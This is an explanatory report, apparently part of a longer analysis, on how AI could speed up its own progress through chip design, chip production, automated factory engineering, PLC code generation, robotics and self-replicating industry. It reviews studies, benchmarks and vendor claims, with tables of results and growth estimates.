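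If the generation time reaches a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened each round. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress might continue at a steady but much higher exponential rate until it approached some limit on what AI can do with the available resources. The steady rate assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain. If the gains grew from round to round, progress would keep accelerating in this phase too.

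Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are probably much easier to measure than r. A mandatory wait before a new model may do research, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, would set a minimum length for each round. This would limit the number of rounds in a year, but not how much a model could gain in each.

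## AI in the design and manufacture of its own chips

Better software may not keep the research loop going if AI researchers run short of computing power for experiments. AI could help to supply more of it by improving either number in this product:

total computing power = number of chips × computing power per chip

The chip technology loop would raise the computing power per chip, and the chip production loop the number of chips.

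### From specification to finished chip

Engineers start with a specification of what the chip has to do and how much power it may use. They then write the chip's logic as code that describes how data moves between circuits at each tick of the clock. A program translates this code into a list of small standard circuits and their connections. Placement gives every circuit a position, and routing adds the wires. Engineers verify the design throughout, because they can't repair a faulty circuit in a finished chip. After final checks, they send the design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

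Chip designers try to improve power, performance and area (PPA) together. A faster circuit often needs more space or electricity, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

AI can help at every step, for example by comparing possible designs, writing code and tests, or placing circuits. But ordinary design software already automates much of this work, so AI is useful only to the extent that it improves on what that software and its users can already do.

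### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, presented a Google system that they said could plan the layout of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google later named it AlphaChip. It places macros, the large ready-made blocks (such as memory) that largely determine where everything else can go:

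1. The program divides the chip area into a grid and groups the small circuits into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros on the grid one at a time.
3. A conventional method arranges the clusters around them.
4. The program calculates the cost of the layout, and the network learns to make this cost lower.

With the weights that Google's engineers recommended to outside testers, the formula is:

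cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how crowded the circuits are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. The network can first be trained on other designs, which Google considers the method's main advantage.

The placement cost function is only a stand-in for chip quality, which engineers can't measure until they finish the layout. *DiversePlace* (November 2026) still describes this as a basic problem of learned placement.

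Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested AlphaChip in 2023 and found that older methods did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the testers had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many programs to collect training experience, stopped training too early and chosen outdated chip technologies.

The San Diego group then repeated the work with Google's own pre-trained network, ten times as many collecting programs, longer training and 7-nanometre designs. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, with data up to November 2025. The table shows one of the larger designs, a 7-nanometre four-core processor. The timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive, so lower is better.

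| Method | Wire length | Total timing shortfall | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing, an older search method | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| Commercial software | 6.1 m | 240 ns | under 1 hour |
| Human expert | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours |

AlphaChip beat simulated annealing on the timing shortfall in more than half of the nine test cases, but human experts had better final results in five of the six cases with large designs. On an older version of the same processor, AlphaChip also used 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing.

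Part of the problem is that the stand-in cost does not reliably predict the final measures. AlphaChip's layout in the table had a better (lower) stand-in cost than the human expert's (0.91 against 1.19), although its wires were over a third longer. Across 30 good layouts of another design, the rank correlation between the cost and each of the five final measures was between 0.05 and 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

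Google's best argument is that it uses AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues report 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of Google's AI chips. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons. *Nature* investigated the criticism and upheld the paper. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Kahng had helped develop one of the methods that Google claimed to beat.

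AlphaChip may well work better on Google's own chips than on public designs, because it was trained on Google's. But as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the original claims. AlphaChip's use in Google's chips shows that AI can help design AI hardware, but it doesn't show that learned placement is generally better than good conventional software.

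### Language models that rewrite circuits

By 2026, AI companies were using general language models for a much larger part of chip design. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first chip for running trained AI models. The company designed it with Broadcom and used its own models to speed up parts of the work.

OpenAI's engineers estimate that changes proposed by the company's models reduced the circuit area by about 13% in one of the chip's main calculating units and 10% in another. The changes worked in the finished chips. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that human experts could have found such savings but would have needed about another month, according to Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*.

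A 10% saving in area makes room for about 11% more circuits of the same kind. By OpenAI's own measurements, Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Most of that much larger advantage probably comes from a design specialised for language models. The comparison used the chips' official power ratings and left out Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

In November, OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* an improvement of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA) on AMD's flagship graphics processor. The baseline was AMD's own "heavily optimized" circuit design. The 14% figure is the best result, and OpenAI does not say how it combined the three measures or how much each one improved.

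To get this result, the model rewrote the code that describes the circuits. It used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip design tools, to check that each new version behaved like the old one and to estimate its power, performance and area (PPA). AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing. The company also confirmed single-digit gains on important parts of its next flagship central processor.

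OpenAI describes the work on the graphics processor as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. That would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace, but only for this part of chip design. Nobody knows whether that pace would continue after the easier savings are gone.

Newer models also seem to be better at designing chips. OpenAI had five of its models improve two small open-source processors, and GPT-6.2 Astra got the highest average score on both. The models scored even higher when they designed the processors from written requirements, but then they could leave out features the originals had to include. The test also allowed designs up to 16 times as large as the original, which would rarely be acceptable in a real product.

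### From a better design to more computing power

Jalapeño went from its first logic code to tape-out in nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware and a co-author of the AlphaChip paper, puts the usual time at 18 months to two years. AI was not the only reason for the difference. Ho says the team had very good engineers and avoided some difficult new technologies, such as stacking chips in three dimensions. The final checks still relied on standard design software.

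Much work also remains between a finished chip design and a working data centre. The table uses Jalapeño's dates where OpenAI or the press has reported them.

| Step | How AI can help | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and early design | Compares options | Often several months |
| Logic code to tape-out | Rewrites circuits, places blocks, writes tests | 9 months for Jalapeño, usually 18 to 24 |
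| Making the first chips | Helps little once production starts | Usually several months |
| Testing and programming | Finds faults and writes software for the chip | About seven months for Jalapeño, from May 2026 to the planned first use |
| Large-scale use | Helps plan the installation | From 2027 for Jalapeño |

OpenAI was using its o3-mini model to help design its Jalapeño chip in early 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expects only a limited number of systems in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* puts the wider rollout in 2027. AI's contribution to the design will therefore have taken about two years to add any computing power, and longer to add much. By then, the models that helped at the start will be long out of date. Any benefit to chip design from the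 much better models of late 2026 will mostly reach data centres in 2028 or later.

A feedback loop can be strong even if it is slow. Davidson and colleagues estimate the returns to research, r, for chip technology as they do for software. Historically, computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research input. They reduce this to 3 because they assume human thinking makes up only 60% of the input, then double it to 6 because more computing power also makes AI more capable. They then reduce it to about 4 because discoveries get harder.

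These adjustments are rough guesses, and today's chip technology may be close to its physical limits, according to the note. But r would have to fall by three quarters to reach the tipping point of 1. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that this loop alone would accelerate at about 65%, compared with 50% for software.

### What AI can and cannot speed up in chip production

A chip factory builds circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer, in hundreds of steps that usually take about three months. AI helps with several parts of this process. Image-recognition software detects defects by examining microscope pictures and separating harmful flaws from harmless marks. Process-control models use sensor readings to predict problems, such as a layer coming out too thick, and correct the machine's settings. Scheduling software decides which wafers go to which machine next, so that expensive equipment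 doesn't stand idle.

All of this increases the output of an existing factory, but only up to a point:

working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × share of chips that work

If AI raises the share of chips that work from 70% to 80%, the factory produces 14% more working chips. After that, even if every chip worked, output would rise only another 25%. Better scheduling has a similar limit, because no machine can run more than 24 hours a day. To keep growing, the industry needs more factories, and AI can't yet shorten most of the delays in building them. The times below are rough figures for advanced chips, and some steps overlap.

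| Step | Usual time | What AI doesn't speed up much |
|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | Two to four years | Construction, permits, connections for water and power |
| Making and installing the machines | Often a year or more | Precision parts from many specialised suppliers |
| Reaching good yields | Several months to over a year | Waiting for test wafers to finish |
| Making the chips | About three months | The sequence of physical steps |
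| Adding memory and building servers | Weeks to months | Shortages of memory and other parts |
| Connecting a data centre | Months to years | New power lines and power plants |

A shortage of one input can hold up the production of AI hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, so chipmakers can't expand faster than ASML delivers them. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three companies with factories of their own. If the supply of processors doubles and the supply of memory doesn't, many of the additional processors will have to wait for memory.

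SemiAnalysis reports that data-centre power constrains OpenAI more than money or floor space. More chips of the same kind would not help a company in this position much, but a chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt would give it up to 1.5 times as much computing from the same power supply. Better chip designs can therefore partly make up for slow construction.

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless give the production loop the best odds, about 80%, but only if robots can do all the work of building chip factories. Twice as many robots could then build twice as many factories and robots, and any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could slow this down, though innovation has made up for such shortages in the past. The estimate does not cover when such robots will exist. Andersson Lipcsey's (2023) review of the economics literature, *The Transformative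 Effects of AI on International Economics*, found no study that gave a time frame for the full automation of computer production.

### Days for software, years for chips

Suppose a company finds a software change every week that makes its AI 1% more efficient, and takes one week to test each change and install it on the chips it already has. After two years and 104 changes, its software is about 2.8 times as efficient (1.01^104).

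Over the same two years, the company designs a chip that does 50% more work. If the company replaces a quarter of its old chips with the new one, its total computing power rises by only 12.5%. The increase reaches 50% only after the company has replaced them all.

But software improvements may get harder to find. If each weekly gain is 5% smaller than the one before, all 104 rounds make the software only about 22% more efficient. The new chip, once in use everywhere, would then contribute more than the software. The two gains multiply, so the combined gain would be 1.22 × 1.5, or about 1.8 times.

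Companies can release new chips more often by working on several generations at once, even if each generation still takes years. OpenAI's second chip is approaching tape-out and its third is in development. Ho doubts that OpenAI will always design chips as fast as it can because, while a 2% software improvement is usually worth installing, a chip that is only 2% better is not worth replacing a whole fleet for.

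The software loop is therefore likely to matter first, followed by chip design and then chip production. Davidson and colleagues' odds also rise in that order. If the software loop fades early, AI progress could slow for years before better and more plentiful chips speed it up again. If it lasts, much more capable AI could be designing the chips and planning the factories, but people or robots would still have to build them.

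## AI that designs and programs automated production

Every automated plant needs engineers to decide how its machines will make the product and to program them. AI that takes over this work automates automation in the most literal sense. Siemens, the German industrial group, describes the goal of its own AI agent as "automating automation".

### From a product to a running line

A company that wants robots to weld car doors has to get through roughly these steps:

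1. Process design: engineers choose the order of operations, the position of the welds and the time each station may take.
2. Choice of machines: they pick robots, grippers, conveyors and sensors that suit the parts, the speed and the space.
3. Control programs: they program the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors, valves and conveyors.
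4. Robot programming: they define each robot's path and what it does when a part is missing or crooked.
5. Safety checks: they work out how the line could injure someone, add fences, light barriers and emergency stops, and test them.
6. Commissioning: they install the line on site and correct it until it runs at the intended speed.

Many manufacturers hire a system integrator, a firm that specialises in this work. Some problems appear only on site. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project where the site had changed since the design phase and a pole now blocked the robot's path.

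Engineers can find some errors earlier through virtual commissioning, in which the control program runs a simulated machine. According to *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026), experts build much of the simulation by hand, tracing the variables in the control program to the matching parts of a mechanical model in a different software package.

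### How much of the cost is engineering

One company interviewed for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) said integration costs four to five times the price of the robot. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a collection of symposium papers, similarly puts the robot at a quarter of the total investment.

Engineering is only part of the cost of an automated line, which also needs hardware such as grippers, conveyors and fences. Unchained Robotics' *how much does a turnkey robotics solution cost* puts all hardware at 40% to 70% of a typical budget, engineering and software at 20% to 45%, and installation, commissioning and training at 10% to 25%. By these figures, which are a vendor's rules of thumb, a project would still cost 55% to 80% as much as before if AI did all the engineering and software work for free.

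The bigger effect could be on which projects are worth doing. Engineering costs about the same whether a line makes a thousand parts or a million, so it adds the most to the cost of each part in small batches. Fraunhofer IPA's *Software Engineering and Systems Integration* gives this as the reason robots are often uneconomical for small production runs. The symposium papers report 26.1 robots per 1,000 employees in industries with large-scale production, such as carmaking, and 0.6 in small and medium-sized companies.

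Chemical plants and refineries have few robots but a lot of control software. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mid-sized plant can keep ten control engineers busy for more than a year.

### Control programs that a language model writes and repairs

A PLC runs its program in short cycles called scans. In each scan it reads all the sensors, runs the program once and updates the motors and valves. The program keeps some values from one scan to the next, so its behaviour depends on earlier events as well as current readings.

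Most systems that generate control code use some version of this loop:

1. A language model reads the requirements and the names of the available sensors and devices.
2. It writes the program.
3. A compiler looks for errors in grammar, names and data types.
4. A formal checker translates the program into a mathematical model and looks for any sequence of inputs that breaks a rule, such as "the pump never runs while the outlet valve is closed". Some systems run the program on test inputs instead.
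5. The language model gets the error messages, repairs the program and submits it again.

In LLM4PLC, an early example from 2024, a person guided the repairs. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM4PLC raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72% in work with a manufacturing testbed. Agents4PLC, also from 2024, divided the work among agents for retrieval, planning, coding, debugging and checking.

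In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran both systems with seven current language models. The researchers work mainly at Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, and its robot subsidiary KUKA. Their own system, SemaPLC, runs each program on test inputs, allows two repairs per failed check, and repeats every check after any change. The table shows how many of 117 small tasks each method passed. "No added tools" means the same agent without SemaPLC's checking tools or collected PLC knowledge.

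| Method | Average of seven models | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No added tools | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC (2025) | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

A program passed if the formal checker confirmed at least 80% of its requirements, so a passing program could still violate some of them. The checker could not decide some requirements, and these counted as failures. In a separate check of 32 programs with timers, it could not decide any of them.

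In a harder test, the systems had to write the logic for one section of a plant inside an existing project. One task, from a refinery, required a setpoint of 500 when the flow was too low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. An early version of SemaPLC's program compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. A test run with low flow exposed the error, and the agent fixed it. Across 65 such tasks, SemaPLC averaged 52 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program, compared with 31 for the next best system. With GPT-5.5, however, it led by only 65 to 64.

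In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about such loops. They connected generated programs to simulated machines and checked whether the machines finished the job. With a single attempt at each program, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases (one function), 84% of medium cases (several functions of one job) and only 25% of hard cases, in which independent jobs share equipment, as they often do on a real line. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in about a tenth of the easy cases and none of the hard ones.

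Adding the checking and repair systems to GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve its results. With SemaPLC, it completed 10% of the hard material-handling cases, compared with 29% in a single attempt. Kim and colleagues had to adapt the systems and limit their budgets, so their findings do not refute the developers' results. The developers also found that GPT-5.5 benefited less than average, gaining 10 points from SemaPLC's tools and PLC knowledge, compared with an average of 17 across the seven models.

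Agents4PLC's formal check can miss errors because the system also generates the rules for the check. In one case, a program waited for confirmation that a receiving device had the workpiece before releasing it, but the device could only confirm this after the release, so the machine never finished. The program passed the check because the rules contained the same misunderstanding.

Other failures depend on timing. In another example from Kim and colleagues, the program signals a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then lifts it. If the gripper closes a little more slowly than usual, it rises without the part. GPT-5.5's programs also broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard motion-control cases that ran.

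*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with reference programs after every scan. About 84% compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly. When models wrote the program directly, the success rate was 87% for tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines and 49% for those with more than 80. Many programs were wrong for a few scans, which can be long enough to open the wrong valve on a real machine. Because these programs then recovered, testing only the final output would have missed 98 of 157 failures.

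All three 2026 studies measured success in software, not on physical equipment. The simulator in *PLCWorld* also doesn't model contact forces or parts that bend, so its success rates don't measure how well a gripper holds a slippery or flexible part.

Spec2Control, developed at the Swiss-Swedish control-system supplier ABB, starts from the documents ABB's customers write. These can run to hundreds of pages of prose, with rules such as letting acid into a reactor only while it is between 20% and 90% full. A language model chooses standard blocks from a library and connects them, and ordinary software then draws the diagram. Koziolek and colleagues report that 98.6% of the connections were correct in 65 test cases.

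The diagram in the main example has 32 connections. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 32 right would be 0.986^32, or about 64%, so about a third of such diagrams would contain a mistake that an engineer has to find. ABB also estimates a labour saving of 94% to 96%. A person takes one to two hours to draw up one section, but extensive testing follows, so the whole project will take much longer than the drawing.

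### Teaching robots new tasks

Engineers usually program an industrial robot to repeat a fixed sequence of movements, which works as long as every part arrives in the same position. AI could write such programs or control the robot's movements directly.

Eureka, which Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training, for example by giving points when a hand holds an object upright. GPT-4 wrote several versions, Eureka trained simulated robots with each, and GPT-4 used the results to write better ones. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The method needs a simulator and a clear measure of success, much like the agents that improve AI training code.

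A language model can also write a task plan that combines ready-made actions such as "open gripper" and "move to box". *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) tested a model trained on 10,000 artificial examples, all with a two-fingered gripper. When the researchers described a suction tool instead, the model used the correct names for the new commands but did not adapt its plan to the way suction works. A factory that changes its tools would need a person to catch such errors.

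Robot foundation models are trained on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. They turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without writing a plan first. Ideally, a factory could then describe a new job in words instead of hiring a programmer.

Their results on unfamiliar tasks are still poor. *π0.5*, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in about 24% of attempts at tasks it had not trained on, according to *Embodied Interpretability* (2026). On familiar tasks, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to zero for putting an object onto a square peg. The failure on the peg task matters for industry because fitting one part onto another is among the most common jobs in assembly.

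*Zero-WAM* (2026) presents a model that attempts a task after being shown a video of a person doing it. It succeeded in 47% of attempts at seven unfamiliar simulated tasks, while two other models reached 17% and 11%. This is a large improvement, but a production line needs a far higher success rate. Even if a robot fails only 1% of the time, at one part every 30 seconds someone has to deal with a failure about every 50 minutes.

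For now, moving a robot model to a new setting usually requires recording demonstrations there and training the model further, as *MotorMind* (2026) explains. This may be easier than writing a conventional program, but each site still needs engineering work.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Before a factory can make a new material, somebody has to find the right ingredients, temperatures and times. A self-driving laboratory automates this search. Software chooses each experiment based on the results so far and translates it into commands for the equipment, which runs the experiment and measures the product. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that most such laboratories have used statistical methods to choose experiments. Many newer ones add language models, mainly to operate the software and read documents.

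The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic materials from powders. Its software proposes recipes based on computed predictions and published papers. Robotic arms mix the powders and heat them in a furnace (*Materials Informatics*, 2026). In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop disputed this and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found its automated method of identifying products from X-ray patterns unreliable. They also argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials. The predictions had assumed a regular arrangement of atoms, whereas in the known versions different elements share the same positions at random. The developers conceded that a person could analyse the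 patterns better but stood by the claim that the laboratory had made the compounds.

The dispute is over whether the software correctly identified what the robots had made, not whether the robots could mix and heat powders for 17 days. The AI Scientist had the same weakness, as it was better at running experiments than at judging them.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had agents state and revise an explanation as they worked. The agents deposited thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, and sometimes chose temperatures at which they expected to fail. In 18 experiments, they found that good crystals formed only between 650 and 690 °C. Testing conditions that are expected to fail is a good way to expose a wrong theory, but this was one series of experiments on a well-known material,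 with temperature as the main variable.

The equipment also limits which materials a laboratory can study. Earlier laboratories for solid materials worked in ordinary air, which ruins many compounds. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory for air-sensitive battery materials. A better language model alone could not have enabled the older laboratories to study such materials.

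### What suppliers sell and what they claim

Siemens now sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside the company's software for programming industrial controllers (PLCs). It writes PLC code, sets up devices, builds operator screens and checks its own results before an engineer reviews them. Siemens says that over 100 companies in 19 countries tried it, that it completes workflows two to five times as fast as people, and that it makes engineering 50% more efficient. Siemens does not explain how it measured the gains in speed and efficiency.

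The two speed figures are compatible only if the agent speeds up just part of the engineers' job. If making some workflows two to five times as fast makes the engineers 1.5 times as productive overall, then by Amdahl's law those workflows previously took up about 40% to 67% of their time.

Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) says the agent can read electrical schematics and set up a standard project from a plain description of the machine. According to the company, setting up a project can take engineers days, while the agent can do it in minutes. Siemens also says it does not aim to replace engineers.

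KUKA has built SemaPLC into its own engineering software. Tu and colleagues say that programming and debugging the controllers for a typical custom project takes about one person-month, and that the average saving reported on internal projects is 45%. That is about two weeks of one engineer's work, on projects that can last several months. One team finished the code for an urgent order in a day, but commissioning had to wait until people could go to the site after a holiday.

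Rockwell Automation (2026) also announced FactoryTalk Conductor, which coordinates AI agents for designing, developing and testing production systems. Innovation Post's *L'automazione entra nel 2027* reports that Steffen Winkler of Bosch Rexroth sees a clear move this year from pilot projects to real use. Winkler has a stake in this claim because he chairs the exhibitors' advisory board of the trade fair where these products were on show.

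Unlike most products of automated lines, control cabinets, which hold a line's controllers and wiring, can be used to build the next line. Ciupek (2026) reports in *SPS 2026* that Weidmüller, a German maker of electrical connectors, is automating cabinet assembly with robots from Neura Robotics. The robots plug cables into terminals, physical work that AI-written code does not replace.

### What people do in factories "without workers"

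Manufacturers sometimes call a plant a "lights-out" or "dark" factory because its machines can work without anyone beside them. The name usually describes the production line, not the whole building. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported on a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms worked around the clock, every day of the year. The factory still had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China.

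People in such factories typically maintain and repair machines, check quality, clear jams and prepare the line for new products. They also handle goods that arrive in unpredictable forms. At its electronics factory in Erlangen, Siemens is still developing a robot that opens cartons and takes out reels of components, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*.

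Planning and engineering staff may not work in the factory. The companies interviewed for *The State of Industrial Robotics* had to bring system integrators back even for small changes to a line. A count of factory-floor workers leaves out such staff.

### Why progress is slower than in software

AI researchers at Weco tested 100 versions of a research agent in eight days, and a bad version wasted only some computing power. Physical tests take longer and can't simply be run in parallel. A thousand trials of a 30-second movement take more than eight hours on one machine, and the machine can't make anything to sell during that time. A simulator is much faster, but a program that works in simulation can still fail on a real machine because a gripper is worn or a part bends.

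Mistakes also do more harm than in software, where a crashed program can be restarted. A robot that moves the wrong way can injure someone or wreck a machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes the same point about laboratories, where a wrong command can waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Engineers therefore limit what an agent may try on real equipment, which also limits what it can learn there.

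A shortage of training data is another problem. Language models learned to program from huge amounts of public code, but most industrial control code belongs to manufacturers who keep it private. KUKA's engineers use models that run inside the company so that project data never leave it. For robots, somebody has to record example movements, often on the same type of robot that will use them.

Finally, factories have different floor plans, machines and controllers, and the survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) finds that common standards for integrating new robot technology are lacking. Siemens can give every customer a better coding agent on the day it is ready, but each customer still has to install the machines, test them with real parts and show that the line is safe.

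## Robots and factories that make more robots and factories

AI can design and program a production line, but people still build the factory, install the machines and keep them running. Production becomes self-building when machines do that work as well.

At present, the number of workers limits how fast production can grow. A company can order twice as many machines, but nobody can manufacture twice as many people to run them. A common formula for an economy's output shows the effect:

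output = capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

If output scales with capital to the power of 0.3, doubling capital (machines and buildings) with the same number of workers raises output by only about 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. If robots do all the labour, factories can build more robots as well as more machines. Doubling both capital and robots doubles output, and the larger output can go towards the next doubling.

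### How fast machines could double themselves

Suppose a set of automated equipment produces new equipment worth half its own value each year and loses 10% of its value to wear. It then grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years, since 1.4 × 1.4 is 1.96. Only the amount of new equipment varies in the table.

| New equipment per year, as a share of existing equipment | Growth after 10% wear | Doubling time |
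|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 25% | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 50% | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 100% | 90% | 1.1 years |

If new equipment falls from 50% to 25% of the existing stock, the stock takes more than twice as long to double, because equipment still wears out at the same rate. The effect is the same whether the machines are half as productive or their owners use half of the output for consumer goods.

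"Equipment" has to include everything the loop needs, such as mines, steelworks, power plants and chip factories. Even if a robot can assemble another robot in a week, the number of robots won't double every week if the motors come from factories that take a year to double their output.

### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis for Forethought, expect the loop to develop in three stages:

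- **AI directs human workers.** People still do the physical work, but AI plans it and tells them how to do it. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- **Robots replace the workers.** With present physical technology, and with AI doing all the thinking, the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year.
- **Nanotechnology takes over.** Extremely small machines build things, including copies of themselves, and might double in number within days or weeks.

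The estimate for human workers depends partly on how much more the best workers produce than average ones. David Manheim, a risk researcher, objected that the analysis assumes a normal distribution of ability. If a few people are many times better than the rest, good direction from AI could help more than estimated.

The estimate for nanotechnology comes from past rates of industrial improvement and from biology, since small organisms can double their numbers that quickly. Davidson and Hadshar treat biology as a rough limit on speed. A reader replied that evolution need not have produced the fastest possible design, so machines might do better. But an organism only has to make more of itself, mostly from water and carbon compounds. Making steel and computer chips as well is much harder, so biology is weak evidence of how fast a system that does so would double.

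### An estimate from the accounts of American industry

The one-year figure for robot factories is easier to check, because governments record what industries need to produce things. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out how much material and equipment each industry needs per dollar of output.
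2. Replace its workers with robots and computing power.
3. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest if they reinvest everything they make.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to do the last step. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes no new technology other than AI and robots that can do all human work.

Robots are a small part of the cost. A robot body that costs $30,000 and works around the clock does about as much work as four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026), the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and computing power cost ten times as much and factories kept their present hours.

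The main estimates allow for longer factory hours, construction delays and more expensive mining.

| Use of output | Factories at emergency hours | Factories running 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Part consumed, in a standard economic model | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Results for other industrial countries are similar. The calculation is good evidence that the physical equipment of a modern economy could reproduce itself quickly, but not that AI will soon be able to run all of it. Robots that often fail to fit an object onto a peg are far less capable than those in the model. Someone who shared the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

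The doubling times also apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* points out that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal. Very fast growth in automated industry can therefore look like a mild boom in the whole economy for a while. If automated industry makes up 5% of an economy and doubles every year while the rest stands still, total output grows by 5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 17% in the third and 30% in the fourth.

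In Binder's simulation, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would compete for the same machinery and construction workers. Factories might also hire more people during the boom.

### How robots are made today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates how many robots the world made in 2025.

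| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoids have the shortest doubling time, but they started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Among these robots, robotic arms do most of the factory work, and their production has grown slowly. All of these doubling times reflect demand and the factories that people have built to meet it, rather than robots reproducing themselves.

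Robots already help to make robots. In 2003 the magazine *Business 2.0* reported that robots at the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc built about 50 others a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Factories like this, known as "lights-out" plants, still need people for maintenance and engineering.

RoboFab, the American company Agility's humanoid robot factory, gives some idea of how much human labor assembly takes. Agility plans to employ 500 people there and make 10,000 robots a year, or 20 per employee, but the factory so far makes only 150 to 500 a year. Denain and Rivière estimate from the staffing of battery and car factories that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, or one for every 80 to 250 robots. Another 40,000 workers would have to build the factories.

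These numbers are small for such a large industry, so using robots to assemble all other robots would free few people. Most of the labour is probably further up the supply chain, in making components, mining metals and generating electricity. No published count seems to cover the human share of the work from the mine to the finished robot.

Parts are a more immediate limit than assembly workers. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that convert a motor's fast, weak motion into the slow, strong motion of a joint. If all suitable reducers now made went into humanoids, they would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Suppliers can expand production because reducers need much less precision than chips, but a humanoid with very dexterous hands could need more than three times as many reducers.

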